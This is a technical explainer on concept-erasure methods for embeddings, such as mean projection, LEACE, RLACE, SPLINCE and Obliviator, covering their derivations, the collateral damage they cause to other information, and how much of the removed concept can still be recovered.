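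Accuracy fell almost to chance in the 2022 experiments, so the word vectors there did not have such a strong skew. But users need to measure accuracy again on any new dataset.

### Deriving LEACE

Many edits make the class averages equal. An affine edit replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. It changes the mean difference from δ to Pδ, so it guards the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. This condition doesn't restrict what P does to other directions. Of the affine edits that satisfy it, LEACE is the one that minimizes the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors.

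The derivation relies on *whitening*, a change of coordinates that makes the data vary equally in every direction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the vectors, and let W be the inverse of its square root. The whitened vector is u = W(x − μ). Each of its coordinates has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The solution then takes three steps:

1. Write each original coordinate, measured from its average, as a weighted sum c·u of the whitened coordinates. Changing the weights from c to c′ changes the coordinate by an average squared amount of |c − c′|², the ordinary squared distance between the two sets of weights.
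2. The class averages of u differ by Wδ. The new coordinate has equal class averages only if c′ is at right angles to Wδ, and the nearest such c′ is the orthogonal projection of c along Wδ.
3. Doing this for every coordinate amounts to deleting the direction Wδ from the whitened vectors and then undoing the whitening.

The result is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ),

where Q is the matrix that keeps only the component along Wδ. If the data do not vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces each inverse. With more than two classes, Q covers all the whitened mean differences. Each coordinate has its own separate solution, so the same edit remains the best one even if a user gives some coordinates more weight than others.

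For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / δ·Σ⁻¹δ] δ.

Mean projection, in the version that restores the overall mean, is

r(x) = x − [δ·(x − μ) / δ·δ] δ.

Both edits move every vector parallel to δ and differ only in how far they move it. Mean projection sets the distance by the vector's position along δ, which may include variation unrelated to the concept. LEACE uses the vector's position along Σ⁻¹δ, the weight vector of a least-squares classifier for the concept, and so discounts variation that is predictable from other coordinates.

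The four points from the earlier example show the difference. In each of them, the first coordinate minus the second is the class signal, 1 or −1. LEACE removes just this signal, which moves each point (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂):

| Original point | Class | After mean projection | Squared change | After LEACE | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | plus | (0, 1) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, −1) | plus | (0, −1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
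| (0, 1) | minus | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−2, −1) | minus | (0, −1) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |

Both edits make the classes identical here. The mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE, but LEACE moves two points that mean projection leaves unchanged.

The two methods coincide when Σ⁻¹δ points in the same direction as δ. This happens when the data are already white, the case that *MidSteer* covers, and when the variation along δ is uncorrelated with the variation at right angles to it.

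A user who knows the label of every text, including new ones, can make an even smaller edit. EleutherAI, Belrose's research group, shows that with classes of equal size, the best edit subtracts δ/2 from every plus vector and adds δ/2 to every minus vector. This makes the averages equal, but the shift depends on the label and can add new information about it to the vectors. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on such vectors often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original ones. Mean projection and LEACE cannot add information about the label, because they compute the edited vector from the original vector alone.

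### Same kernel, different range

The *kernel* of a projection is the set of directions it deletes, and its *range* is the subspace that contains its outputs. Mean projection and LEACE have the same kernel, the line along δ. In the four-point example, the range of mean projection is the vertical axis, and the range of LEACE is the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal.

Mean projection is an orthogonal projection because it moves points at right angles to its range. LEACE is usually an oblique projection, which moves them at another angle. Guardedness fixes only a projection's kernel, so the range can vary. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place in its range, but another range may lie closer to the data and allow a smaller edit.

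Two projections with the same kernel delete the same information. In the example, anyone can turn (0, x₂) into (x₂, x₂) and back. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularization therefore makes the same predictions after either projection. The range does affect a frozen classifier, because its weights cannot adjust to the new position of the data. SPLICE, the method Holstege and colleagues propose, has the same kernel but uses a range that preserves the vectors' covariance with the task label.

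An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. LEACE moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), increasing its length from 1 to about 1.41. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of language models, the vectors in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix in proportions that kept the total variance from growing. Both matrices send δ to zero, so any mixture does too, and the concept remains linearly guarded.

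### SAL and RLACE

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) starts from covariance instead of averages. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, compute the covariance between every coordinate of the vectors and every column of the concept label. They then use a singular value decomposition to rank directions by their covariance with the label, and delete the leading ones. The user chooses how many to delete, for instance by stopping where the covariance drops sharply.

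If the concept has two values and the label is a single number, the covariance is p(1 − p)δ. Only one direction has covariance with the label, so SAL and mean projection delete the same direction. If the concept has more than two values, deleting every direction with non-zero covariance removes the same subspace as the multi-class version of mean projection. Deleting only some of those directions leaves some linear information about the concept.

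The experiment by Shao and colleagues seems to contradict this. On gendered words chosen as in the mean projection tests, deleting one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100 percent, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2 percent. The likely reason is that the vectors were not centred, although SAL's formula assumes that they average to zero. Without centring, and with one label column per class, the calculation yields multiples of the two class averages instead of their difference. The leading direction can then mostly reflect what the averages have in common, so removing δ completely requires deleting both directions.

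RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), finds its projection through a game between two players. One chooses the weights of a linear predictor to minimise its loss. The other chooses an orthogonal projection, which deletes a fixed number of directions, to maximise that loss. For squared loss, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the best projection deletes the covariance between the vectors and the label. With a two-valued concept and centred data, the deleted direction is again δ.

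"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure," the paper that introduced RLACE, gives no exact solution for logistic loss. The set of projection matrices is hard to search because an average of projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages. It alternates between a gradient step for the predictor and one for the projection, and returns the matrix to the larger set after each round.

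Deleting one direction from BERT vectors of biographies with RLACE reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.3 to 52.5 percent. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5 percent. Deleting one direction with INLP left accuracy at 99.0 percent, and deleting 100 reduced it to 53.2 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues took the RLACE result as evidence that a single direction can contain all the linear information about gender.

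The theorem about equal averages shows that this must be so, at least when loss is the measure. It also gives the exact solution to the logistic version of the game. If the projection may delete only one direction and the predictor has an adjustable threshold, deleting δ is the only way to raise the predictor's loss to that of a constant guess. For a two-valued concept, RLACE therefore searches for a direction that mean projection finds by subtracting one class average from the other. Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE, which also needs no search, was about 100 times faster than RLACE in their experiments.

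| Edit for a two-valued concept | Kernel | Range | Linear guardedness on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, or SAL with centred vectors | δ | at right angles to δ | exact |
| LEACE | δ | at right angles to Σ⁻¹δ | exact |
| RLACE, one direction | a learned direction close to δ | at right angles to that direction | approximate |
| INLP, one least-squares round | Σ⁻¹δ | at right angles to Σ⁻¹δ | not in general |

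### The worst-case argument for the mean difference

LEACE is the best edit on average over the data. Nora Belrose has also argued, in a piece published by EleutherAI, that the mean difference δ is the best direction in the worst case, when the classifier is unknown. The argument is about adding a multiple of δ to a vector to strengthen a concept, as researchers do when they steer a language model, and does not directly concern deletion.

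Suppose a model computes a concept from its internal vectors with an unknown linear function, β·x + α. A researcher has labels for roughly the same concept, but some may be wrong. For example, people's labels for true and false statements may include common misconceptions, while the model computes something closer to the truth. The argument assumes only that the model's function predicts the researcher's labels with lower loss than a constant guess. The loss must be convex, and a higher score must never increase it on plus examples or reduce it on minus examples.

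It follows that β·δ is positive. If it were zero or negative, the plus class's average score would be no higher than the minus class's. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with its class average would not increase the loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average would not increase it either, because this does not lower the plus score or raise the minus score. The resulting constant guess would do at least as well as the model's function, which contradicts the assumption.

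Adding a step along δ therefore always raises the model's score. No other direction has this guarantee. Suppose δ = (2, 0) and the added vector is (0.8, 0.6), which points mostly the same way. If β is a positive multiple of (1, −2), then β·δ is positive, but the score falls because (1, −2)·(0.8, 0.6) = −0.4. The post also proves that any β with a positive β·δ satisfies the assumption after suitable rescaling and with a suitable α, so the assumption does not rule out this case.

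One step in the published proof, that for any other direction the drop in the score can be arbitrarily large, is too strong. The drop is limited in general, because very large weights would produce very large losses and violate the assumption. The conclusion still holds, since any drop is worse than the guaranteed rise along δ.

However, that rise can be arbitrarily small, because the assumption allows β to be tiny or nearly orthogonal to δ. The argument therefore establishes only the sign of the effect. If β is known, the most effective direction is β itself.

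The difference can be large. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test that steered an image generator towards pictures of a kuvasz, a breed of dog. An image classifier recognised the breed in 6.2 percent of the pictures made with a mean difference and 30.5 percent of those made with a learned direction. This was only one target class, but it shows that the direction that is safest when we don't know which model will read the representation can be a poor choice for a particular model.

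The assumption that the model reads its representations linearly can also fail. If the model used one fixed linear function, adding the same vector would change its score by the same amount for every text. But in experiments on 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering along the difference between class means moved some examples the wrong way, which a single linear function cannot explain. This happened more often when the two classes overlapped heavily along the line between their means.

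The argument does not favour mean projection over LEACE. For a two-valued concept, both methods move every vector along δ, the direction the argument supports. They differ in how far they move each vector, which the argument does not determine.

Wrong labels can also make deletion fail where addition still works. Suppose the researcher's labels give a mean difference of (1, 0), but the concept the model uses has a mean difference of (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) still moves the model's score in the right direction if the model's function puts positive weight on the first coordinate. Deleting (1, 0) leaves a difference of (0, 1), which a linear classifier can still use to predict the model's concept.

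The case for LEACE is stronger when a frozen model will read the vectors, because it achieves the same linear guardedness with a smaller average change. LEACE requires an estimate of Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries for vectors of 768 numbers, while mean projection needs only the two averages. Unlabelled texts can supply much of the data for estimating Σ. LEACE's advantage depends on squared distance being a good measure of damage. A small change can still remove something that a task needs, and neither method uses the task label.

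## What else is lost when one concept is removed

Collateral loss is information other than the target concept that an edit removes or distorts. Removal is permanent because if an edit gives a nurse's biography and a surgeon's the same vector, for example, no later classifier can tell them apart. Distortion shifts or rescales information but leaves it in the vectors, so a classifier can correct for it if refitted on them. A frozen classifier can't, and neither can a similarity search, which compares the edited vectors as they are.

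Researchers who remove concepts from image generators have a similar problem. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses the term "collateral forgetting" for worse performance on concepts close to the suppressed one. Its tests include prompts for these nearby concepts and for unrelated controls such as "cactus" and "jellyfish", which helps to separate damage to related concepts from general damage. In biographies, profession would be one of the concepts close to gender.

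### The angle between concept and task

Let τ be the average vector for nurses minus the average vector for surgeons, and let c be the cosine of the angle between τ and the direction that mean projection deletes. Mean projection removes the part of τ along that direction, which is |c| times as long as τ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the remaining part is √(1 − c²) times as long as τ.

| Cosine c | Length of τ that survives | Accuracy in the example below |
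|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 97.2% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 94.5% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 80.8% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 61.1% |

The last column assumes two equally common professions whose vectors are normally distributed around their averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The averages are 4 units apart before projection. If they were 10 units apart, accuracy would still be 98.5 percent at a cosine of 0.9, because the remaining gap of 4.4 units would be more than four standard deviations.

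The loss in accuracy also depends on the spread along the deleted direction. Suppose that this spread is 10 instead of 1, that the professions' averages are 4 units apart, and that the difference between them, τ, has a cosine of 0.9 with the deleted direction. Most of τ then lies along a direction so noisy that a good classifier hardly uses it. Deleting that direction shortens τ by 56 percent but lowers the best linear classifier's accuracy only from 81.3 to 80.8 percent.

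A cosine of 0 does not rule out damage either. For example, suppose each point has the form (s + n, n + 0.2z), where s is the task label, z is the concept, n is noise, and each is independently 1 or −1. The task's mean difference is (2, 0) and the concept's is (0, 0.4), so they are at right angles. Before the edit, the first coordinate minus the second is s − 0.2z, which always has the same sign as s. Mean projection removes the second coordinate and leaves only s + n, and no threshold on s + n can predict s correctly more than 75 percent of the time. The second coordinate does not predict the task by itself, but a classifier could use it to cancel the noise in the first.

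Correlated concepts often have similar directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity photographs, where both often appear in pictures of men. The cosine between their directions is therefore a useful warning, but only refitting a classifier can measure how much task information is lost.

### What "only gender" can mean

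The directions for two concepts can overlap even when a network keeps the concepts perfectly separate. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the second is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, apart from some noise. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of women and men and, as in the earlier example, 80 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men are nurses.

The women's average is (1, 0.8) and the men's is (0, 0.3), so the mean difference is (1, 0.5), where the 0.5 comes from profession. The cosine between this direction and the mean difference between the professions is 0.80, so removing this direction leaves 60 percent of the length of the professions' mean difference. Some of the lost length was gender information, since nurses in this dataset are more often women. Between a nurse and a surgeon of the same gender, 89 percent of the original distance remains.

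Mean projection, in the version that restores the overall mean, changes the profession coordinate as follows:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.11 |
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.71 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0.31 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | −0.09 |

Women and men now both average 0.55. Because more of the women are nurses, equalizing the averages requires moving women towards the surgeons and men towards the nurses. Before the edit, a frozen classifier that labels everyone above 0.5 a nurse did not use gender. Afterwards, female nurses are closer to its threshold than male nurses are, so noise will cause it to miss more of them, and mean projection here creates the kind of gap it is meant to reduce.

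Whether this counts as collateral loss depends on which features belong to the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) uses a causal definition, under which a feature belongs to gender if changing the person's gender would change the feature. Only the first coordinate meets this definition. Deleting it would leave the professions' positions unchanged, but guessing that every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man would still be right 75 percent of the time.

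Linear guardedness instead uses a statistical definition, under which anything that helps a linear classifier predict gender counts as gender information, including profession. No edit can satisfy both this definition and the causal one on this dataset. The statistical definition is the right one for privacy, since a recipient of the representations can exploit any clue to gender. A researcher testing whether a language model uses gender needs the causal definition, because if profession were removed too, its effect could not be separated from that of gender.

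An analyst who has both labels can get closer to the causal edit by averaging within one profession. Among nurses alone, the women's average minus the men's is (1, 0), the pure gender direction. Kumar and colleagues similarly obtain a clean probe by training it on examples that all have the same task label. Averaging within one profession leaves fewer examples for estimating the direction, and it gives up linear guardedness over the whole dataset.

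### Correlated features in learned directions

Kumar and colleagues proved that a classifier trained to predict gender may also use profession, even when the gender features alone predict gender perfectly. They assumed that the vectors store the concept (here, gender) and the task (here, profession) in separate coordinates, and that the classifier maximises its margin, the distance from its border to the nearest points, as an SVM does.

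A clean classifier uses only the concept's coordinates. The remaining assumption is that the task's coordinates also separate, by concept, the few points nearest its border. If so, tilting the border slightly to use the task's coordinates as well moves it further from all of these points. Points deeper inside each class are far enough away that they don't limit the margin after a small tilt. The tilted classifier therefore has a wider margin, so training selects it even though it is no more accurate.

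Four points, written as (task, concept), show the effect. The plus class contains (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the minus class contains (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A classifier that uses only the concept coordinate has a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally gives the widest possible margin, 1.41, so an SVM's direction is 45 degrees away from the concept's.

The mean difference avoids this error. The class averages are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so mean projection deletes exactly the second coordinate and preserves the task. Its success depends on a different condition: the task's coordinates must have the same average in both concept classes. This condition doesn't require separate coordinates, perfectly separable classes or a margin. If the averages differ, the mean difference tilts towards the task, as it did for the nurses and surgeons. A dataset can also favour the SVM, if the points near the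 border are balanced but those further away are not.

Kumar and colleagues then studied how a tilted direction affects INLP. The first projection usually mixes the two kinds of feature, so the task's coordinates now depend partly on the concept, and later projections can't undo this. Each further projection onto a new direction shortens the vectors, until nothing is left. Mean projection also mixes the features whenever the averages overlap, but it doesn't eventually destroy the vectors, because it deletes only one direction for a two-valued concept.

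Their experiments with INLP show how much other information can be lost when a concept is removed. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then froze them. Removing the concept should not have affected these classifiers. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between the task and concept labels except zero. On two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, correlation led to accuracies below 60 percent, where chance is 50.

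Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On artificial texts, the task was to detect number words, the concept to remove was sentence length, and the two labels agreed in 80 percent of the examples. When accuracy began to drop, changing a text's length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit, so the classifier had become more dependent on the concept INLP was removing. These experiments did not test mean projection, which limits the damage by deleting only one direction. But in the example of the nurses and surgeons, one deletion was enough to make a classifier depend on gender when it had not done so before.

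### Preserving a chosen task

If a user knows which task matters, the edit can take its label into account. Holstege and colleagues called their method for this SPLICE in a preprint and SPLINCE (Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation) in the version published at NeurIPS 2025. SPLINCE removes all covariance between the vectors and the concept label while preserving their covariance with the task label. For two-valued labels, the edit must send δ to zero and leave τ unchanged. Of the edits that do both, SPLINCE makes the smallest average squared change.

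Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE then share one formula,

r(x) = x − [v·(x − μ) / v·δ] δ,

and differ only in the vector v, which determines how far each point moves along δ:

- In mean projection, v = δ.
- In LEACE, v = Σ⁻¹δ.
- In SPLINCE, v = Σ⁻¹(δ − kτ), with the number k chosen to make v·τ zero.

Because v·τ is zero, the edit moves points that differ only along τ by the same amount, so the distance between the average nurse and the average surgeon doesn't change. No such v exists if τ and δ point in the same or opposite directions, since the edit can't both delete a direction and preserve it.

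The constraint makes the edit larger. On whitened data, where mean projection and LEACE coincide, SPLINCE's average squared change is 1/(1 − c²) times theirs, where c is the cosine. That is about 1.6 times at a cosine of 0.6 and 5.3 times at 0.9. SPLINCE therefore distorts the vectors most when the cosine is high, which is also when the task most needs protection.

SPLINCE also can't bring back deleted information, because it has the same kernel as mean projection. With the two coordinates for gender and profession, mean projection leaves a line of points on which the professions' averages are 60 percent as far apart as before. SPLINCE restores the full distance by stretching the line to 1.68 times its length. This stretches the noise equally, so nurses and surgeons overlap as much as they do after mean projection, and female nurses still lie between male nurses and male surgeons. SPLINCE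 helps classifiers and language models that can't adapt to the shorter distance.

### Stereotyped and factual gender

Some occupation words, like "waitress", have a gender by definition, while others, like "nurse", have one only by stereotype. A developer might want to remove stereotyped gender from a language model's vectors but keep factual gender, so that the model still refers to a waitress as "she".

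If the directions for stereotypical and factual gender overlap, deleting the stereotype direction also removes some information about factual gender. SPLINCE can keep the vectors' covariance with factual gender unchanged, but the model's choice of pronouns may then depend on factual gender more than before.

A regression coefficient, a common measure of such dependence, gives the effect of one variable while holding the other fixed. Covariance doesn't control for the other variable, so the two measures can diverge when stereotyped and factual gender are correlated.

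For example, suppose that factual and stereotyped gender each have a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that a linear pronoun score has a covariance of 1 with each. Both regression coefficients are then 0.67. An edit that reduces the covariance with stereotyped gender to 0 and keeps the covariance with factual gender at 1 changes the stereotyped coefficient to −0.67 and the factual coefficient to 1.33. The factual coefficient doubles because it offsets the new negative effect of the stereotype.

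The higher coefficient may suit a developer who wants pronouns to follow facts more closely, but it is a distortion for a researcher who wants to know how the original model would behave without stereotypes.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed other methods on benchmarks such as *Bias in Bios*, but it protects only the tasks whose labels the user supplies. Other recent methods try to limit damage without such labels. *MANCE*, for instance, restricts its changes to the region that the vectors of natural texts occupy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that removed gender from BERT vectors of the *Bias in Bios* biographies without using profession labels. At nearly the same level of gender removal, this method kept profession accuracy roughly 13 to 18 percentage points higher than the methods it was compared with. The size of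 the loss therefore depends on how the edit is made as well as on the correlation between gender and profession.

### Searching and clustering edited vectors

Removing a concept can also make vectors more useful. Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about the source from embeddings of political texts before clustering them, and the clusters improved with all ten embedding models they tested. When they clustered congressional bills and newspaper articles using MiniLM, a small model, purity (the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster) rose from 0.346 to 0.507.

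Document search improved more on datasets where a single direction accounted for more of the variation in the vectors, with a correlation of 0.79. That direction often reflected source or language. In a set of Swiss court summaries, for instance, it separated German texts from French ones almost perfectly.

Many of the search experiments also favoured removal because they used pairs of documents about the same event, such as two summaries of one court case from different sources. When every case appears in both sources, subject and source are uncorrelated, so the mean difference between the sources contains little information about the subject. Topics in the clustering data were not deliberately balanced in this way, but removal improved the clusters there too.

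Fan and colleagues then tested whether the edit harmed performance outside the training data. They fitted LEACE to one pair of sources, either bills and newspaper articles or two collections of Supreme Court summaries, and applied the same edit to the embeddings of texts from standard benchmarks. Average performance did not fall on legal or news search, and scores on eight tests of sentence similarity mostly stayed the same or rose negligibly. The largest gain on a legal search task was from 0.197 to 0.218.

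The benchmark results are good evidence that deleting one direction out of hundreds does no general damage. They are weaker evidence that information closely correlated with the source survives, because the benchmarks did not target it. Removal also failed to help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which had only a handful of articles. The results may differ for mean projection, because similarity search depends on a projection's range as well as its kernel.

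### Bias in concepts nobody considered

Similarity searches usually compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which divides out their lengths. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) shows that, because of this, removing one concept can increase biases unrelated to it. The paper defines the bias of a vector v between two groups as its cosine similarity to one group's vector minus its cosine similarity to the other's.

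Suppose a search for "a photo of a dog" has a vector v of length 1, with a component of length 0.6 in the directions for indoor and outdoor backgrounds. Its cosine similarity with the vector for labradors is 0.2 higher than with the vector for pit bulls. If the breed vectors are at right angles to the background directions, deleting those directions from v leaves its dot products with the breed vectors unchanged. But the deletion shortens v to 0.8, so the difference in cosine similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

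In general, the bias grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is now the share of v's length that lies in the deleted directions. When c is 0.9, the bias more than doubles. If the other concept's vectors are not at right angles to the deleted directions, a second term can add to the bias or reduce it. The derivation holds for any orthogonal projection, including mean projection when the overall mean is not added back.

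If only the search vector changes, this factor multiplies every similarity equally, so it can't reorder the results of a single search. It still matters if a program compares similarities with a fixed threshold. But mean projection normally edits the stored texts too, which gives each text its own factor, so the order can change.

Gerych and colleagues propose a rotation called WRING, which works in three steps:

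1. Remove the part of v that lies in the concept's directions, and record its length.
2. Find the direction within the concept's subspace that is equally similar to every group, such as "indoors" and "outdoors".
3. Add a vector of the recorded length in that direction.

The result has the same length as v, so a bias at right angles to the concept does not change. But WRING does not guarantee linear guardedness. If the recorded length tends to be greater for one group than another, a linear classifier can detect that difference along the added direction.

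The researchers tested WRING on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. In searches of photographs of faces and dogs, WRING changed the bias in concepts that were not targeted much less than projection did. However, their measure includes only the size of a change, so a reduced bias counts the same as an increased one. Their projection also removes the directions of the group averages themselves, including whatever the averages have in common. Mean projection removes only the difference between the averages and will usually shorten the vectors less.

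In a test on hair colour, removing gender narrowed the accuracy gap between genders but widened the gaps for age and skin tone. The gender gap fell from 17.0 percentage points to 11.9 with projection and 9.2 with WRING. The gap between age groups rose from 1.6 points to 5.1 with projection and 4.1 with WRING. WRING did worse on skin tone, raising the gap from 5.3 points to 8.9, compared with 6.4 for projection.

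## How the removed concept can still be recovered

An edit can damage other information in the vectors and still leave the target concept recoverable. Researchers call the concept information that remains "leakage". Some of it is in patterns that a linear classifier cannot use. The edit can also create leakage, because it uses the labels to compute class averages and can thereby encode those labels in the edited dataset, even if the original vectors were unrelated to them.

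### Differences that equal averages hide

Suppose one class has half its points at 1 and half at −1 on a line, and the other has half at 3 and half at −3. Both classes have mean 0, so mean projection has nothing to remove, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But every point in the first class is at distance 1 from zero, and every point in the second is at distance 3. A small network can compute the distance of a point x from zero by adding the positive part of x to the positive part of −x, then classify every point correctly with a threshold at 2.

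Classes can also differ in how their coordinates vary together. If the points of one class are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and those of the other are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each coordinate has the same average and spread in both classes, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. A vector of 300 numbers has 44,850 pairs of coordinates, and equal class averages don't constrain how any pair varies together.

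Real word vectors contain such patterns, so a small network could still identify gender with 81.6 percent accuracy after mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 85.0 percent accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, so removing many more directions did not hide gender any better.

Tests of LEACE are also informative about mean projection, because the two methods delete the same direction for a two-valued concept, and the first layer of a network can undo the difference between their outputs. In principle, an attacker who trains a classifier to recover the concept can therefore do so equally well after either method. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports attacks on LEACE with DIAL, a collection of tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English. The dialect label is a proxy for the author's race. LEACE lowered a network's accuracy in predicting this label only from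 88.0 to 84.5 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. For gender in the *Bias in Bios* biographies, accuracy fell from 99.4 to 98.6 percent.

For GloVe word vectors, the network still identified gender with 96.3 percent accuracy after LEACE, compared with 81.6 percent in the 2022 test of mean projection. The two tests used different sets of words and different networks, so the higher figure doesn't show that LEACE leaves more gender information behind than mean projection does. Measurements of leakage depend heavily on the test, and any such figure is a lower bound because a stronger attacker may recover more.

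### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, the method that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* proposes, tries to make the full distributions of the classes match. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within class A) + (average similarity within class B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

The similarity of two vectors x and y is exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With σ = 1, two random draws from the class at ±1 have an average similarity of 0.57, two from the class at ±3 have 0.50, and one draw from each class has 0.07. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.93, even though the two classes have the same mean. With this similarity function, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

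LEOPARD searches for the orthogonal projection that minimizes MMD² while keeping a user-chosen number of dimensions. An orthogonal projection is simple and cannot increase distances, but it can remove a nonlinear pattern only by deleting directions in which the pattern lies. In the example with ±1 and ±3, it has to delete the whole line.

The method worked best when a first stage removed the difference between the class averages. The paper describes this stage as an orthogonalised LEACE projection. For a two-valued concept, this is mean projection, because only one orthogonal projection removes the direction between the two class averages and nothing else.

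Without mean projection as a first stage, LEOPARD had to reduce BERT's 768 dimensions to 10 to bring a newly trained network's gender accuracy on the biographies down to 58.8 percent. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 53.4 percent. With mean projection first, LEOPARD could keep 250 dimensions at a similar gender accuracy of 59.7 percent, and profession accuracy was 70.1 percent. Mean projection is therefore a useful first step in nonlinear removal, even though it does little by itself against a nonlinear attacker.

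On DIAL, LEOPARD with this first stage kept only 15 of 300 dimensions. Race accuracy fell to 57.2 percent, and sentiment accuracy (predicting whether a tweet was happy or sad) fell from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. FaRM and KRaM, two older methods that edit the vectors with a neural network, both did better, lowering race accuracy to 53.7 percent and keeping sentiment accuracy at 73.9 percent.

### Removing statistical dependence

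Stronger attacks can make such results look worse. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attacked several earlier methods, including FaRM and KRaM, with various nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy any classifier reached. On BERT vectors of the biographies, even the best of these methods let a classifier predict gender with accuracy 8 points above chance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* had measured only about 3 points for KRaM on the same kind of vectors. Its researchers used their own implementation, which may explain part of the gap.

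Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, is designed to make the edited vectors statistically independent of the concept. In the example with ±1 and ±3, x has no covariance with the class, but x² does, because it is 1 in one class and 9 in the other. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up such squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions of the vector and the label. For suitable families, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the label are independent.

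Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. It trains a network whose output has a low HSIC with the concept and a high HSIC with the original vectors. If the user has task labels, the network can also preserve the HSIC with those.
2. It considers functions of this output that have no covariance with the concept, and selects those most closely related to the information worth keeping. Their values become the input to the next round.

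Older kernel methods transform the vectors nonlinearly once and then remove the concept linearly. This protects against linear classifiers in the transformed space, but a nonlinear classifier can still recover the concept there. Obliviator trains against nonlinear functions of its final output, and it lowered the strongest attacker's accuracy to about chance on all three main datasets.

The loss in task accuracy depended on the vectors and the sample. With vectors from DeepSeek, a larger language model than BERT, and with profession labels available, profession accuracy fell only mildly. Akbari and colleagues also used a sample in which 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80 percent of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Removing race information reduced sentiment accuracy more in this sample than in a balanced one.

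Obliviator's output may also have a different number of dimensions from the original vector, as *MANCE* points out, in which case a researcher can't put it back into the language model to continue the computation.

### Small steps among natural vectors

MANCE leaves the number of dimensions unchanged. It assumes that vectors computed from real texts occupy only a small, structured part of the space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. Each round consists of these steps:

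1. A nonlinear network trained to predict the concept supplies the direction in which a small change to the vector would alter its prediction most.
2. The algorithm finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors and computes the main directions in which they vary.
3. It keeps only the part of the change that lies along these directions, and limits its length to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

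Every eight rounds, the algorithm trains a new network on the edited vectors, because the old one may have relied on a pattern that the edits removed.

The tests of MANCE covered 119 settings. The 39 text settings combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The other 80 settings covered 40 attributes of face photographs, each with two sets of control attributes. The attacker was a newly trained two-layer network.

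The researchers set limits on how much accuracy each method could lose on a control task, such as predicting profession after removing gender. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the full version of MANCE left the attacker 1.6 points above chance on average in the text settings, compared with 18.3 points for LEACE. With a limit of 3 points, MANCE's average was 0.0. MANCE stayed within the 1-point limit in 33 of the 39 settings and within the 3-point limit in 37, and the averages exclude the other settings. A variant that ignored the neighbours left the attacker 5.7 points above chance with the 1-point limit and 9.8 with the 3-point limit, so restricting the steps helped.

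Gender was the hardest of the three text concepts to remove because it is correlated with profession. The attacker's accuracy at predicting gender was at chance for only 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, and for 12 of the 13 when it could fall by up to 5 points.

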